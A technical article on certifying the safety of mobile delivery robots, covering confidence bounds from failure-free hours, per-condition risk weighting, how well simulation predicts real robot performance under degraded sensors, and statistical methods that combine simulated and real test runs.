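One crash in a million miles gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.7 crashes per million miles. The true rate could be much lower than one, since even a rate of 0.05 per million miles would produce at least one crash in about 5% of such records. At 5 mph, a million miles takes 200,000 hours, so the upper bound is about 2.4 crashes per 100,000 hours. This is the highest the hourly bound could be, because a slower average speed would mean more hours. At 2.5 mph, the robots would have taken 400,000 hours, and the bound would be half as high.

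The result is about 24 times the highest failure rate that level d permits. Coco's robots may still meet level d, because a crash isn't the same as a dangerous failure of a safety function, but the record is far too short to support a claim that they do.

The mileage is Coco's own rounded figure, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked it. Remote operators monitor the robots, so the record describes the robot and its operator together. The operator seems to have made this crash worse, but operators may have prevented collisions at other times. The claim also covers only one kind of event, so it leaves out, for example, the Coco robot that a train destroyed in Miami two months earlier.

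This hazard should be measured per pass of a glass shelter, not per mile. If the robots pass one shelter every ten miles, a million miles contains 100,000 passes, and the upper bound is 4.7 crashes per 100,000 passes. If they pass one only every 100 miles, the bound per pass is ten times higher. By the same reasoning, Starship's 4,000 earlier passes of the Tallinn junction ruled out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above about one in 1,300.

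### What breaks the calculation

The 3/T formula assumes a constant failure rate, but a software update can change the rate. Serve's robots now behave differently near bus shelters, so their earlier hours there don't measure the current failure rate. If the 2,000-robot fleet gets new software every 30 days, each version runs for only 480,000 hours. Even with no failures, the bound for each version would be about six failures per million hours, so the company could not show that it had met its target of one unless it carried over some earlier hours. To do that, it would have to show that the update left the relevant functions unchanged, which is hard for a retrained neural network.

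Avride's operating hours in Jersey City can't fully represent the streets of Philadelphia, where it introduced its robots in March 2026. Running 2,000 robots also doesn't provide 2,000 independent tests, because they share the same software and low sun on a clear evening may affect hundreds of them within the same half hour. A fleet that has worked for 188 days hasn't operated through a full year of weather.

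The record also has to include every failure. If the company notices only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/T. The company could realistically miss some, because a safety function can fail when nobody is in the robot's way.

Rare conditions are harder to assess because they may account for most of the risk but few of the operating hours. If low sun accounts for 2% of a fleet's three million hours, the robots have spent 60,000 hours in it. Having no failures in that time shows only that the failure rate in low sun is below 50 per million hours. The average risk across all conditions may be acceptable even though someone who uses a west-facing crossing every evening faces a much higher risk.

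### Testing each condition separately

The remedy is to estimate the failure rate in each condition and then weight it by how often the robot will meet that condition:

overall rate = Σ (share of hours × rate in that condition)

In a hypothetical record of 10,000 hours, the company counts every unplanned contact. Contacts happen more often than dangerous failures, so the record can contain enough contacts to compare conditions.

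| Condition | Hours | Contacts | Contacts per 1,000 hours | Share of hours on the new route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary daylight | 9,000 | 9 | 1 | 70% |
| Darkness | 900 | 9 | 10 | 20% |
| Low sun | 100 | 5 | 50 | 10% |

The fleet's overall rate is 23 contacts in 10,000 hours, or 2.3 per 1,000. The company now wants to use the robot on a route with more evening deliveries and streets that face the sunset. The expected rate there is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 7.7 per 1,000 hours, more than three times the old average, although the robot hasn't changed. Low sun caused about a fifth of the contacts in the old record but would cause almost two-thirds on the new route.

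The low-sun contact rate is also the least certain. Five contacts in 100 hours give an estimate of 50 per 1,000 hours, with an upper bound of 105, about twice the estimate. The company should spend its next test hours in low sun, because another 100 hours in ordinary daylight would add almost no information.

Weighting doesn't reduce the total running needed to prove that a dangerous failure is rare. If the fleet has had no failures, all the remaining risk could lie in one condition. To support a rate of one failure per million hours, the fleet must run in each condition for three million hours multiplied by that condition's share of use. If low sun makes up 2% of use, that means 60,000 hours in low sun. If the fleet has only 15,000 hours there, the bound on the overall rate is 3 × 0.02 / 15,000, or four per million hours, even if it has ample hours in every other condition.

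Testers can accumulate encounters faster by staging them. At one pass a minute, a robot can drive past a glass panel 3,000 times in 50 hours. If it detects the panel every time, the chance of a miss is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, for that panel in that light. But a robot that meets such a panel every two hours could still miss one every 2,000 hours. Staged tests are therefore good at exposing weaknesses, but proving that failures are very rare takes far more passes.

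### Can earlier evidence reduce the hours?

The 3/T formula leaves out everything engineers knew before the robot started work, such as the design of its stop function and how that function performed in tests. Bayesian methods start with a belief about the failure rate and update it as operating hours accumulate.

With no useful prior knowledge, this doesn't help much. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered an assessor who begins with no preference among possible rates. After t hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another s hours is:

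chance of no failure in the next s hours = t / (t + s)

After three million clean hours, the chance of another three million is therefore only 50%.

Earlier evidence can improve on that. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied a cautious version of the method to self-driving cars. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can support, and the calculation assumes the worst case consistent with them. Suppose the assessor of the example robot believes, with some level of confidence, that its failure rate is no higher than one in ten million hours. In the worst case, the rate is exactly that if the assessor is right and just over one in a million if not. These are the clean hours needed to become 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in a million:

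| Confidence before operation | Clean hours needed | Fleet time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million | 204 days |
| 80% | 1.7 million | 108 days |
| 90% | 830,000 | 52 days |

Strong evidence from before deployment can thus shorten the required running by months, but only if it justifies the 90% confidence. It might do so for a bumper circuit made of parts with a long service history, but it is hard to think of evidence that would justify 90% confidence in such a low rate for a neural network that has to detect people in low sun. With the same two possible rates, even one dangerous failure during the 830,000 hours would leave the assessor only about two-thirds confident in the lower one.

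Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation*, suggest a more modest use of the record. The operator justifies a limited period of use and extends it as failure-free hours accumulate, rather than trying to prove a very low failure rate permanently. This is easier because, under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 500,000 failure-free hours give about a 95% chance of another 25,000 without a failure. That would cover a month's work for 100 robots, roughly the number now in Chicago, if each runs for eight hours a day.

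This works well for a city pilot if the next month resembles the previous ones. If the company enters a new district, updates its perception software and starts night deliveries in the same month, the earlier operating hours provide very little evidence of safety under the new conditions.

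## Do results in simulation predict what the physical robot will do?

Simulation can often identify the better of two navigation systems, but it is poor at predicting how often either will fail. In one warehouse experiment, two systems scored 72% and 71% in simulation, then 55% and 83% on the physical robot. Evidence about degraded sensors is weaker, because few people have run the same tests with them both in simulation and on a robot.

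### Ranking, drop and failure rate

Suppose that in simulation robot A hits something in 1% of runs and robot B in 2%, and that a smeared lens raises these rates to 2% and 4%. On the physical robots, the rates are 5% and 10% with a clean lens, and 30% and 40% with a smeared one. The simulator ranks the robots correctly in both conditions, but its collision rates are too low by a factor of 5 to 15. It also predicts that the smear will double each robot's collision rate, when the actual increase is sixfold for A and fourfold for B.

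A developer choosing between two options only needs to know which performs better, while a retention score depends on the size of the performance drop. A certifier needs the real failure rate, or at least an upper limit on it. A simulator that always overestimates failures could provide that limit, but someone would have to show that it overestimates them in the conditions that matter.

Most studies test something closer to the ranking, using Pearson's correlation. With x for each system's simulated score and y for its real one:

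r = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ (x − x̄)² × Σ (y − ȳ)²)

Pearson's r is 1 whenever the points, each pairing a system's simulated and real results, lie on a rising straight line. If three systems collide in 1%, 2% and 3% of simulated runs and in 10%, 20% and 30% of real ones, r is 1, although the simulator underestimates every rate tenfold. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) adds that r is unstable when the systems perform about equally well in reality, and that it doesn't directly measure whether the simulator ranks the systems correctly.

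Some researchers therefore also report the mean maximum rank violation, which *SimFoundry* (2026) defines. For each system, they take the largest difference in real-world score between it and any system that the simulator wrongly ranked above or below it. They then average these differences over all systems, so zero means the simulator ranked every pair correctly.

### A room and its copy

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) set the pattern for this kind of comparison in *Sim2Real Predictivity*. They scanned a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory and loaded the scan into Habitat, the simulator that NavTrust also uses. They then tested nine versions of navigation software on the same journeys in the real room and the simulated one. Each version attempted five journeys three times in each of three layouts of cardboard boxes, for a total of 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. The real runs took 40.5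 hours, and the simulated runs took less than a minute.

With the simulator set up as in a 2019 research competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the systems succeeded in almost every simulated run, but their results on the robot varied widely. The correlation for SPL (success weighted by path length) was higher, at 0.603, but the simulator still ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of systems in the wrong order.

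A large part of the problem was that simulated robots slid along walls instead of stopping. The simulator recorded the straight-line distance between the start and end of each slide as the distance travelled, even if that line cut through the wall. The trained systems exploited this, and some of their recorded routes were shorter than the shortest possible route. The physical robot has a bumper that forces it to stop on contact.

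Kadian and colleagues then tried the simulator with sliding on and off and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best match came with sliding off and no movement error, which raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL and reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs to five. This is surprising because the movement errors came from measurements of real robots, so making one part of a simulator more realistic doesn't guarantee better predictions. The shape of the room did matter, since deleting 5% of the triangles that make up the scanned surfaces lowered the correlation by 23%.

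The tuned simulator also predicted absolute scores fairly well. Averaged over the results that Kadian and colleagues list for each system, the gap between simulated and real SPL fell from 0.14 to 0.05 after tuning. The remaining gap was at most 0.04 for the six systems that used a depth camera or plain colour images, but 0.08 to 0.16 for the three that first estimated depth from the colour image, so the extra learned step seems to have made the simulator less accurate.

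These results probably somewhat overstate how well simulation predicts the real robot's behavior, because Kadian and colleagues chose the simulator settings that best fitted the same nine systems and the same real runs. If we treat the nine as a random sample, the 95% interval for the 0.844 correlation runs from about 0.41 to 0.97. They also chose boxes as obstacles because the robot's sensors could detect them easily. A run with up to 40 collisions could still count as a success, so even a perfect match between simulated and real success would not have predicted safety.

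Their settings did influence later work. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) adopted them, including the ban on sliding.

### A warehouse robot

Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI for Intralogistics*, compared three versions of a system that steers a warehouse robot with a single colour camera. They work for the robot's maker, Idealworks, and for NVIDIA, which supplies the software tools. The three versions have the same design but different training. One trained only in NVIDIA's general simulated environments, one in a simulated copy of the test building, and one in that copy plus photorealistic versions of the same footage. Each had about 30 real trials per scenario:

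| Training | Open floor, simulated | Open floor, real | Obstacles, simulated | Obstacles, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General environments | 90.3% | 100% | 51.3% | 6.7% |
| Copy of the building | 93.0% | 100% | 72.0% | 54.8% |
| Copy plus photorealistic footage | 92.0% | 100% | 71.0% | 83.3% |

On the obstacle course, the simulator identified the worst version but could not separate the other two. The correlation is still 0.91 because the worst version is so far from the rest. The mean maximum rank violation, 19 percentage points, is a better measure of the problem.

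The simulator also mispredicted how much performance would drop when obstacles were added to open floor. Both locally trained versions dropped 21 points in simulation, but on the robot one dropped 45 points and the other 17. Even on open floor, where every real trial succeeded, the order of travel times in simulation was the reverse of the order on the robot. The fastest version in simulation was the slowest on the robot, at 41.3 seconds, and the slowest in simulation was the fastest on the robot, at 27.0 seconds.

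Abi Hana and colleagues warn against comparing absolute success rates, because they could place the real obstacles only approximately and varied the simulated scenes more widely. These differences also weaken the comparison of drops in success rate, but they don't explain the gap between the two locally trained versions, which both faced the same physical course. With about 30 trials each, that gap is unlikely to be chance, though its true size could be anywhere from 6 to 50 points.

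More likely, one version had come to rely on the look of simulated images. The simulated test couldn't reveal this because its images had the same look. The same applies to degraded sensors, since a simulator that doesn't reproduce glare can't expose a weakness to it.

Success also favoured the wrong system in one respect. On the obstacle course, the version with 83.3% success had an average of 0.24 collisions per trial, while the one with 54.8% had none. (The first pair of figures doesn't quite fit together. A collision was supposed to end a trial as a failure, which would allow at most 0.17 collisions per trial.)

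### Photorealistic copies of rooms

Researchers can now build simulated rooms from ordinary photographs or video. A technique called Gaussian splatting represents the scene as a huge number of soft, coloured blobs, which a computer can quickly draw from new viewpoints. The resulting pictures look much more like real camera images than those from older simulated homes.

In *EmbodiedSplat*, Chhablani, Ye and colleagues (2025) recorded university rooms with a phone, then trained robots in simulated copies of those rooms to find the place shown in a photograph. They report correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between simulated and real success rates. But each system made only ten real runs, all in one lounge, and a 70% success rate over ten runs has a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 93%.

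Absolute success rates differed considerably. Systems with extra training in the copies mostly scored above 80% there, but 40% to 70% in the real lounge. The step limit may explain part of this gap, as it was 1,000 in simulation and 100 on the robot. Two other systems, trained only in a copy of the lounge, were nearly perfect in that copy but succeeded in 50% and 10% of real runs.

Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *HumanoidVLN*, ran one instruction-following system on a walking robot for ten journeys in a pantry and ten in a studio, and ran the same 20 journeys in simulation. The distance from the goal at which the robot stopped had a correlation of 0.935 between the real and simulated journeys. This correlation measures whether the same journeys were difficult in both settings. Because the study tested only one system, we can't tell from this result whether the simulator ranks systems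 correctly.

The error in stopping distance from the goal differed by an average of 0.68 m between the paired runs, ignoring direction. Differences in opposite directions almost cancelled out, so the average with direction included was 0.04 m. A difference of 0.68 m is a good match for a benchmark that counts anything within 3 m of the goal as a success, but the example robot needs 0.55 m to stop, so an error of that size could cause it to hit a person. Pham, Dao and colleagues describe the study as a pilot and don't claim that its results apply to other scenes.

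Whether a simulator overstates or understates a robot's success also depends on how it handles contact. Habitat's sliding made robots look better than they were. *GASE* (2026) tested Uni-NaVid in a splat reconstruction and on a robot, and found lower success in simulation because the simulated collisions were stricter than real ones. A strict simulator is safer for setting a limit on failures, provided its sensors are no better than the real ones.

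### Simulators that learn from video

A learned video simulator is a neural network that takes the current camera image and the robot's next movement, and generates the images that should follow. It has no 3D model of the room. Published checks of these simulators against real runs mostly involve robot arms, which work in a small space in front of fixed cameras.

*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compares each system's scores in generated video and on a real arm, using the same 20 starting positions per task. Simulated and real scores correlated strongly in all four tasks, but the simulated scores tended to be slightly too high in three. *RLVR-World* (2025) tested four versions of control software on six drawer tasks and reports that success rates in generated video were closer to the real rates than those in handcrafted simulators. People had to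 judge whether each generated run had succeeded, because automatic judging was unreliable.

Studies of robot arms that use conventional or reconstructed scenes tend to be larger than navigation studies. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* covers more than 1,500 paired runs, and *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between results on its simulated picking task and those from 752 real trials. But simulated results can correlate closely with real ones and still be consistently too high or too low. In *DREAM* (2026), the correlations for three systems were 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, and simulation ranked the systems correctly, but simulated success was 7 to 14 points too low in all but one case.

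For navigation, *Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a robot that trained inside a learned video model and then worked in six real scenarios. This shows that the training was useful, but not that results in the video model predict how often the physical robot would fail.

The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) also warns that agreement between simulated and real results depends on which systems the researchers tested. A simulator tuned on familiar systems may misrank one that goes somewhere new or exploits a flaw in the generated images. Sensor degradation could easily take a robot somewhere new. A robot with a smeared lens strays into places that healthy robots avoid, and the network may have been trained on little video from those places.

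### NavTrust's physical runs

Jiang and colleagues did test degraded sensing on a robot. They ran Uni-NaVid, which uses only colour images, and ETPNav, which also uses depth, on a RealMan robot in one robotics laboratory. They counted how many moves and turns each needed to reach the goal:

| Condition | Uni-NaVid | ETPNav | ETPNav trained on corrupted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 25 steps | 25 steps | Not reported |
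| Low light with noise | Failed | 50 steps | 42 steps |
| Blacked-out frames | Failed | 52 steps | 46 steps |

These results agree in direction with the simulated ones. In simulation too, blacked-out frames hurt Uni-NaVid more than ETPNav, and training on corrupted data helped ETPNav. The runs also show that ETPNav can finish a real journey with badly degraded colour images.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the robustness gains "transfer effectively to real-world conditions", which is more than these runs can support. Their text doesn't state how many attempts each entry represents. If each represents a single attempt, two systems that each succeed half the time would produce this pattern of two failures and two successes by chance 1 time in 16. Step counts also don't show whether the robot touched anything, and they can't confirm the size of a drop in success rate. ETPNav's journey roughly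 doubled in length and its simulated success rate fell by 15 points, but the second figure can't be worked out from the first.

The physical results do not cover depth corruption, although depth noise caused the most severe failures in simulation. L3MVN and VLFM, the two systems that depth noise almost completely disabled, were also not run on the robot.

It is also unclear whether the corruptions were physical or added in software. Randomly blacked-out frames almost certainly came from software, but Jiang and colleagues could have produced low light by switching off lamps. If they applied the same software filter as in simulation, the test shows that the filter has similar effects on real and simulated pictures, but not that it resembles a dark room, where the camera would also lengthen its exposure, blur the picture and perhaps lose some depth readings. If the filter changed only the colour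 image, ETPNav would still have had good depth readings.

### Why degraded sensors are hard to simulate

Habitat calculates depth from the geometry of the scene, so every distance is exact unless testers add errors. Jiang and colleagues consider this lack of errors the main gap between simulation and reality for robots that use depth. For example, if the 3D model includes a glass door, the simulated camera measures its distance perfectly. If the scanner missed the glass, the model has an opening there, and the simulated robot drives through without a collision. A real robot can measure the distance to the furniture behind the door and then hit the glass, which neither simulation reproduces.

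Simulated errors also tend to change too quickly. Testers typically draw new random noise for every frame, but a real error can last for a whole approach. Suppose the example robot fails to detect a glass door in 90% of frames, and it takes about 43 frames between 2 m from the door and its last chance to stop at 0.55 m. If each miss is independent, the chance of missing the door in all 43 frames is 0.9⁴³, or about 1%. If the angle and the light determine whether the robot detects the door for the whole approach, the chance is 90%, so the robot usually hits the door even though its error rate per frame is the same.

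NavTrust's blackouts have this weakness, since each frame goes black independently with a fixed probability. If that probability is 50%, a sequence of thirty frames will be entirely black about once in a billion times. A loose cable can easily black out a real camera for that long, which is one second at 30 frames per second.

Independent noise can also make a test too harsh. Large random depth errors can put false obstacles in new places with every frame. A real camera that measures a wall 5 cm too far away does so consistently, and the robot can still find the corridor. VLFM's complete failure under depth noise may therefore overstate how badly it would do with a real depth camera, depending on the size and pattern of that camera's errors.

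The simple filters also don't model the optics. NavTrust simulates lens flare as a bright patch at a random place in the colour image, whereas real flare comes from a lamp or the sun, moves predictably as the robot turns, and may coincide with bad depth readings. Its missing-depth corruption deletes values or makes them too large, but a real glass door affects one particular region, where the sensor reports plausible distances to whatever lies behind the glass.

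Photorealistic reconstructions solve part of this problem. *POINav* (2026) reports that a simulated robot looking for a coffee shop stopped slightly off target, and attributes this to the difficulty of telling the entrance from the panels beside it in the reconstructed glass front. A simpler model would not have reproduced that difficulty. But a reconstruction that looks like glass doesn't necessarily reproduce the errors a depth camera makes at glass. A basic splat reconstruction also keeps the lighting from the day of the recording, so testers can't simply move the sun to simulate another time of day.

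Errors in the reconstruction can also hide hazards. Pham, Dao and colleagues had to modify a standard splat method because they found it produced poor surfaces at blank walls, furniture edges and thin structures, which are also difficult for depth cameras. *Wanderland* calls existing reconstructions from video alone unsuitable for benchmarking because their appearance and geometry differ too much from the real place.

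Benchmarks usually apply one corruption at a time, but low light, noise and motion blur occur together at dusk. NavTrust's twelve image and depth corruptions form 66 pairs, or 1,650 combinations at five severities each. Testers can't safely estimate the combined effect of two corruptions from their separate effects. If blur leaves a robot with 90% of its performance and missing depth leaves it with 80%, multiplying gives 72% for both together. The true figure could be far lower if the robot relies on depth data when its images are blurred.

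### Sensor models and recordings

One of the two main alternatives to simple filters is a physics-based sensor model, which imitates how the sensor takes a measurement. For a stereo camera, the simulator renders the left and right infrared images, including projected dots, reflections and sunlight. It adds the blur and noise that the exposure time would cause, then runs the camera's own matching software on the pair. Blank walls and repeated patterns should then cause errors for the same reasons as in a real room. For a time-of-flight camera, the simulator follows light along several routes to each pixel and adds up the returning waves, which reproduces multipath error.

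The other alternative is to record a real sensor while it is degraded and play the data back to the software.

| Method | Clean glass door | Low sun | Images respond to the robot's movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple corruption | Missing or altered distances | Bright patch, often in a random place | Yes |
| Physics-based model | Errors follow from the glass and the viewing angle | Effects follow from the sun's position and the exposure | Yes |
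| Recording | Real errors from that door | Real effects at that time of day | No |

Simple corruption takes little effort and works with any simulator. It can include some physics, as in NavTrust's low-light noise, which combines the random arrival of photons with errors from the camera's electronics. Training on artificial degradation can carry over to real conditions. Aher's monitor, trained only on artificially degraded pictures, recognised real fog, rain and snow fairly well.

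A full physics-based model needs much more information, such as how well each fabric reflects infrared and how the camera maker's software rejects doubtful matches. If those details are wrong, the model may be inaccurate despite the effort of building it.

Recordings contain the sensors' real errors, including ones that nobody thought to model. But they can't change in response to the software's output, so if the software turns left where the recorded robot turned right, there are no images of what the robot would see next. Recordings are therefore better for testing person detection and runtime monitors than for testing a whole journey.

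The most useful approach is probably to check the simulated sensor against recordings from the real one. A maker could drive the robot towards a glass door at several angles and times of day, then repeat the approaches in simulation. The comparison should cover where in the picture the errors occur, whether they make the door seem nearer or further away, and how many frames they last. A simulated error that lasts three frames is a poor substitute for a real one that lasts sixty, even if the two look alike in a still image.

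### What simulation is good for

Simulation is still necessary because it can repeat a run exactly while changing one thing, such as the amount of dirt on the lens. In a real building, the light, the battery level and the position of every obstacle also change a little between runs. Simulation also allows far more runs. Abi Hana and colleagues had 640 simulated trials per environment in their first benchmark, compared with about 30 real trials per scenario. Their production system succeeded in every real trial, but after 30 successes in a row, we can only be 95% confident that the failure rate in that scenario is below about 10%.

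Simulation can also find mistakes that don't depend on realistic images of things like glass or sunlight, such as the program in Bae and colleagues' simulated kitchens whose speed limit never took effect. Engineers can try to reproduce a specific simulated failure on the robot, but a simulated success is weaker evidence because the simulator may have left out whatever would have caused a failure.

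The strongest argument for simulation is that some tests are too dangerous to run with people, such as freezing a robot's depth image while a toddler walks towards it, or blinding its camera at the top of an occupied staircase. But there is the least evidence that simulated results carry over for these same tests. Kadian and colleagues used stationary boxes. Abi Hana and colleagues sent other robots across the physical robot's path, but they didn't recreate that scenario in simulation. Testers could start gathering this evidence by pulling a soft, child-sized dummy in front of a slow robot whose camera image is frozen, and running the same scene in the simulator.

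## How can simulation count towards certification?

Simulation can help a certifier by finding failures for engineers to reproduce on the robot, estimating how often rare failures happen, and reducing the number of physical runs needed to measure ordinary performance. Finding failures requires the least trust in the simulator, because a physical test confirms or refutes each result. The other two uses produce numbers that are only as reliable as the real-world data they are based on.

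### Searching for failures

Most random simulated runs are uneventful, so they are a slow way to find failures. Adaptive stress testing looks directly for the likeliest way to make the robot fail. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as:

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), subject to sₜ ∈ E

Here s is the state of the simulated scene at each step, a is the disturbance applied at that step, and E is the set of failures, such as hitting a person. P is the probability of the whole sequence in the simulator.

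Suppose the example robot drives at 1 m/s towards someone standing 2 m ahead, and its software checks for people ten times a second. It gets about 14 checks before it is too late to stop. With a clean lens, it misses the person in 1% of checks. One approach in 10,000 starts with a smeared lens, which raises the miss rate to 90%. The search then works like this:

1. Reset the simulator to the starting scene.
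2. Choose a disturbance, such as a smear on the lens or a missed detection.
3. Move the simulation forward one step. The simulator returns the probability of that step and whether the robot has hit the person.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is a collision or time runs out.
5. Score the run by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities. If there was no collision, subtract a large penalty, usually smaller for a near miss.
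6. Use reinforcement learning to adjust the choice of disturbances towards higher scores, and start again.

With a clean lens, 14 misses in a row have a probability of 0.01¹⁴, or 10⁻²⁸, which gives a score of −64.5. With a smeared lens, the probability is 0.0001 × 0.9¹⁴, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, which gives a score of −10.7. A successful search therefore finds the smear. The engineers can then put a similar smear on the real lens and drive the robot towards a dummy.

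*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) argues that the most likely failure also provides a useful bound, since no other failure is more likely. But the bound applies to each failure sequence separately, so the total probability of failure can be much higher. A million different sequences, each with a probability of one in ten million, would together make one run in ten fail. The bound also assumes that the search has found the most likely failure, which reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee.

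The method can also test perception alone. *How Do We Fail?* (2022) removed points from the sensor data of self-driving cars until the software made serious errors. Compared with random search, it found failures in a larger share of scenes, and those failures were more likely to occur. Another method that removed points more aggressively found tracking and prediction failures in still more scenes. The number of failures found depends partly on how aggressively the search removes points, and it is not a failure rate.

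Finding no failure in simulation proves little, because the simulator may leave out disturbances that matter. If the maker in the example had left out smeared lenses, the most likely remaining failure would have had a probability of 10⁻²⁸, which an assessor could mistake for proof of safety. Assessors should therefore ask for the list of simulated disturbances, the assumed probabilities, the number of simulated runs, and how many of the failures engineers reproduced on the robot. After a fix, the maker needs to repeat the search, because the change may have introduced a different failure.

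### Estimating how often rare failures happen

Importance sampling makes rare conditions common in the test and then corrects for having done so. In the form that Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, give, the estimate is:

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ F × p(x) / q(x)

F is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it doesn't, p(x) is the frequency of that run's conditions in real use, and q(x) is their frequency in the test.

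Suppose that strong glare affects one approach in 1,000, and that the robot fails to stop in 5% of those approaches and in no others. The true failure rate is 0.001 × 0.05, or one in 20,000. With ordinary sampling, there is a 61% chance that none of 10,000 simulated approaches will fail. If half the runs have glare instead, about 250 will fail. Each failure gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.002 / 10,000, which is again one in 20,000. Its standard error is about 6% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about five million runs to be as precise.

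That precision doesn't cover the assumed frequency of glare. If glare really affects one approach in 200, the true failure rate is five times as high, and more simulated runs won't reveal the mistake. Suppose the maker got its figure from a log of 3,000 real approaches, three of which had glare. The 95% interval for the frequency of glare runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%, so the failure rate could be anywhere from one in 97,000 to one in 6,800, even if the simulated 5% is exactly right. The cheapest way to improve this estimate is to log more real approaches, because a company can count glare in its ordinary camera recordings without waiting for a crash.

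The method also assumes that the tester knows which conditions cause failures. An ordinary run without glare has a weight of about 2, a thousand times that of a run with glare. A single unexpected failure among the 5,000 ordinary runs would raise the estimate from one in 20,000 to one in 4,000. Even if none of them fails, the failure rate in ordinary conditions could be as high as 3/5,000, or 0.06%, which is twelve times the original estimate. The tester would need far more ordinary runs to rule out a rate that high.

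Mahboob and colleagues point out that in robotics, the weighted runs are usually physical, and the simulator mainly helps the tester choose the conditions. This is safer because the 5% then comes from the real camera, but the weights still depend on how often those conditions occur. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern about self-driving cars, where a mistaken model of real conditions can bias the guarantee.

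### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

Prediction-powered inference uses real runs to correct a simulated average. The tester runs some journeys both on the robot and in the simulator, with the same route, obstacles and sensor condition. The estimate is:

real performance ≈ simulated average + average of (real − simulated) on the paired runs

Suppose the robot succeeds in 93% of 10,000 simulated runs, and on 100 paired runs it succeeds 94 times in simulation and 91 times in reality. The estimated real-world success rate is then 93 − 3 = 90%. Subtracting the paired difference removes the simulator's average error, so the estimate is unbiased even if the simulator consistently overstates the success rate.

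What matters is whether the simulator predicts which runs will fail. Suppose the success rate is 90% in both settings, so each result has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With a correlation of ρ between the paired results, n pairs and N further simulated runs, the standard error is:

√(2 × 0.09 × (1 − ρ) / n + 0.09 / N)

The 100 real runs alone would give a standard error of √(0.09 / 100) = 0.030. Adding simulation reduces this to 0.019 if the correlation between simulated and real outcomes is 0.8, which is about what 244 real runs would achieve. At a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is still 0.030, so the simulation contributes nothing, and at lower correlations it makes the estimate less precise.

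This correlation compares individual runs of one robot, which is a harder test than comparing the scores of several systems, as most correlations in the previous section did. If the robot fails in ten of 100 real runs, a correlation of 0.8 means that the simulated robot also fails in about eight of those ten and in two others. At 0.5, it fails in five or six of the ten.

A tester can limit the damage from a poor simulator by giving its results less weight. This is the method of control variates, which *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) had already used in robotics. With the best weight, the standard error is never larger than with real runs alone:

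| Correlation | Full weight | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.043 | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.026 |
| 0.8 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| 0.95 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

In practice the tester has to estimate that weight from the same few pairs, which adds some error.

### How much testing has this saved?

Badithela and colleagues used prediction-powered inference on a robot arm that picks up objects, with 60 paired trials. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, used control variates for a self-driving car and a four-legged robot:

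| Test | Correlation | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, one-task software | 0.72 | Over 25% of real trials |
| Arm, general software, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Arm, general software, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |
| Car, distance to nearest vehicle at intersections | 0.995 | 138 pairs did the work of 807 real samples |
| Legged robot, error in following speed commands | 0.07 | Almost none |

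The second and third rows use the same arm, software and simulator. The only change was to leave out the fourth starting position, which was difficult both in simulation and in reality. The simulator evidently predicted that this position was harder, but not which attempts from the other three would fail. The same could happen with degraded sensors. A simulator may correctly predict that robots do worse in the dark without predicting which runs in the dark will fail. It would then not reduce the real-world testing needed for a test done entirely at night.

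The car's result is exceptional because its simulator reconstructed the recorded drives. For the legged robot, Luo and colleagues used 50 of the 200 pairs to learn a mapping from simulated to real results, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They calculate that 145 pairs would then match 200 real tests. But the mapping also required 50 real tests, so the net saving is only five tests.

Badithela and colleagues made a simulator more predictive by averaging 20 simulated attempts from slightly different starting positions for each real one, and by using the same random seed in both settings. Adding simulated runs helps only up to a point, because the variation in the differences between real and simulated results limits the improvement. For the general software with four starting positions, the gains had levelled off by about 500 additional simulations.

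Pairing real runs with exact simulated copies can be impractical when sensors are degraded, because a particular smudge on a lens is hard to reproduce in a simulator. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a neural network to predict the real result from information such as a photograph of the starting scene. The network can learn from simulations, older software versions or other cities, and real runs then correct its average error. The method reduced the variance of the estimate by 15–20% when a driving system trained in the United States moved to Germany. It reduced the variance by 38.4% in a test that used data from earlier software versions, though there a more complete simulation stood in for the real world. The runs used for the correction must come from the conditions where the robot will work, so daylight runs can't correct a prediction for dusk.

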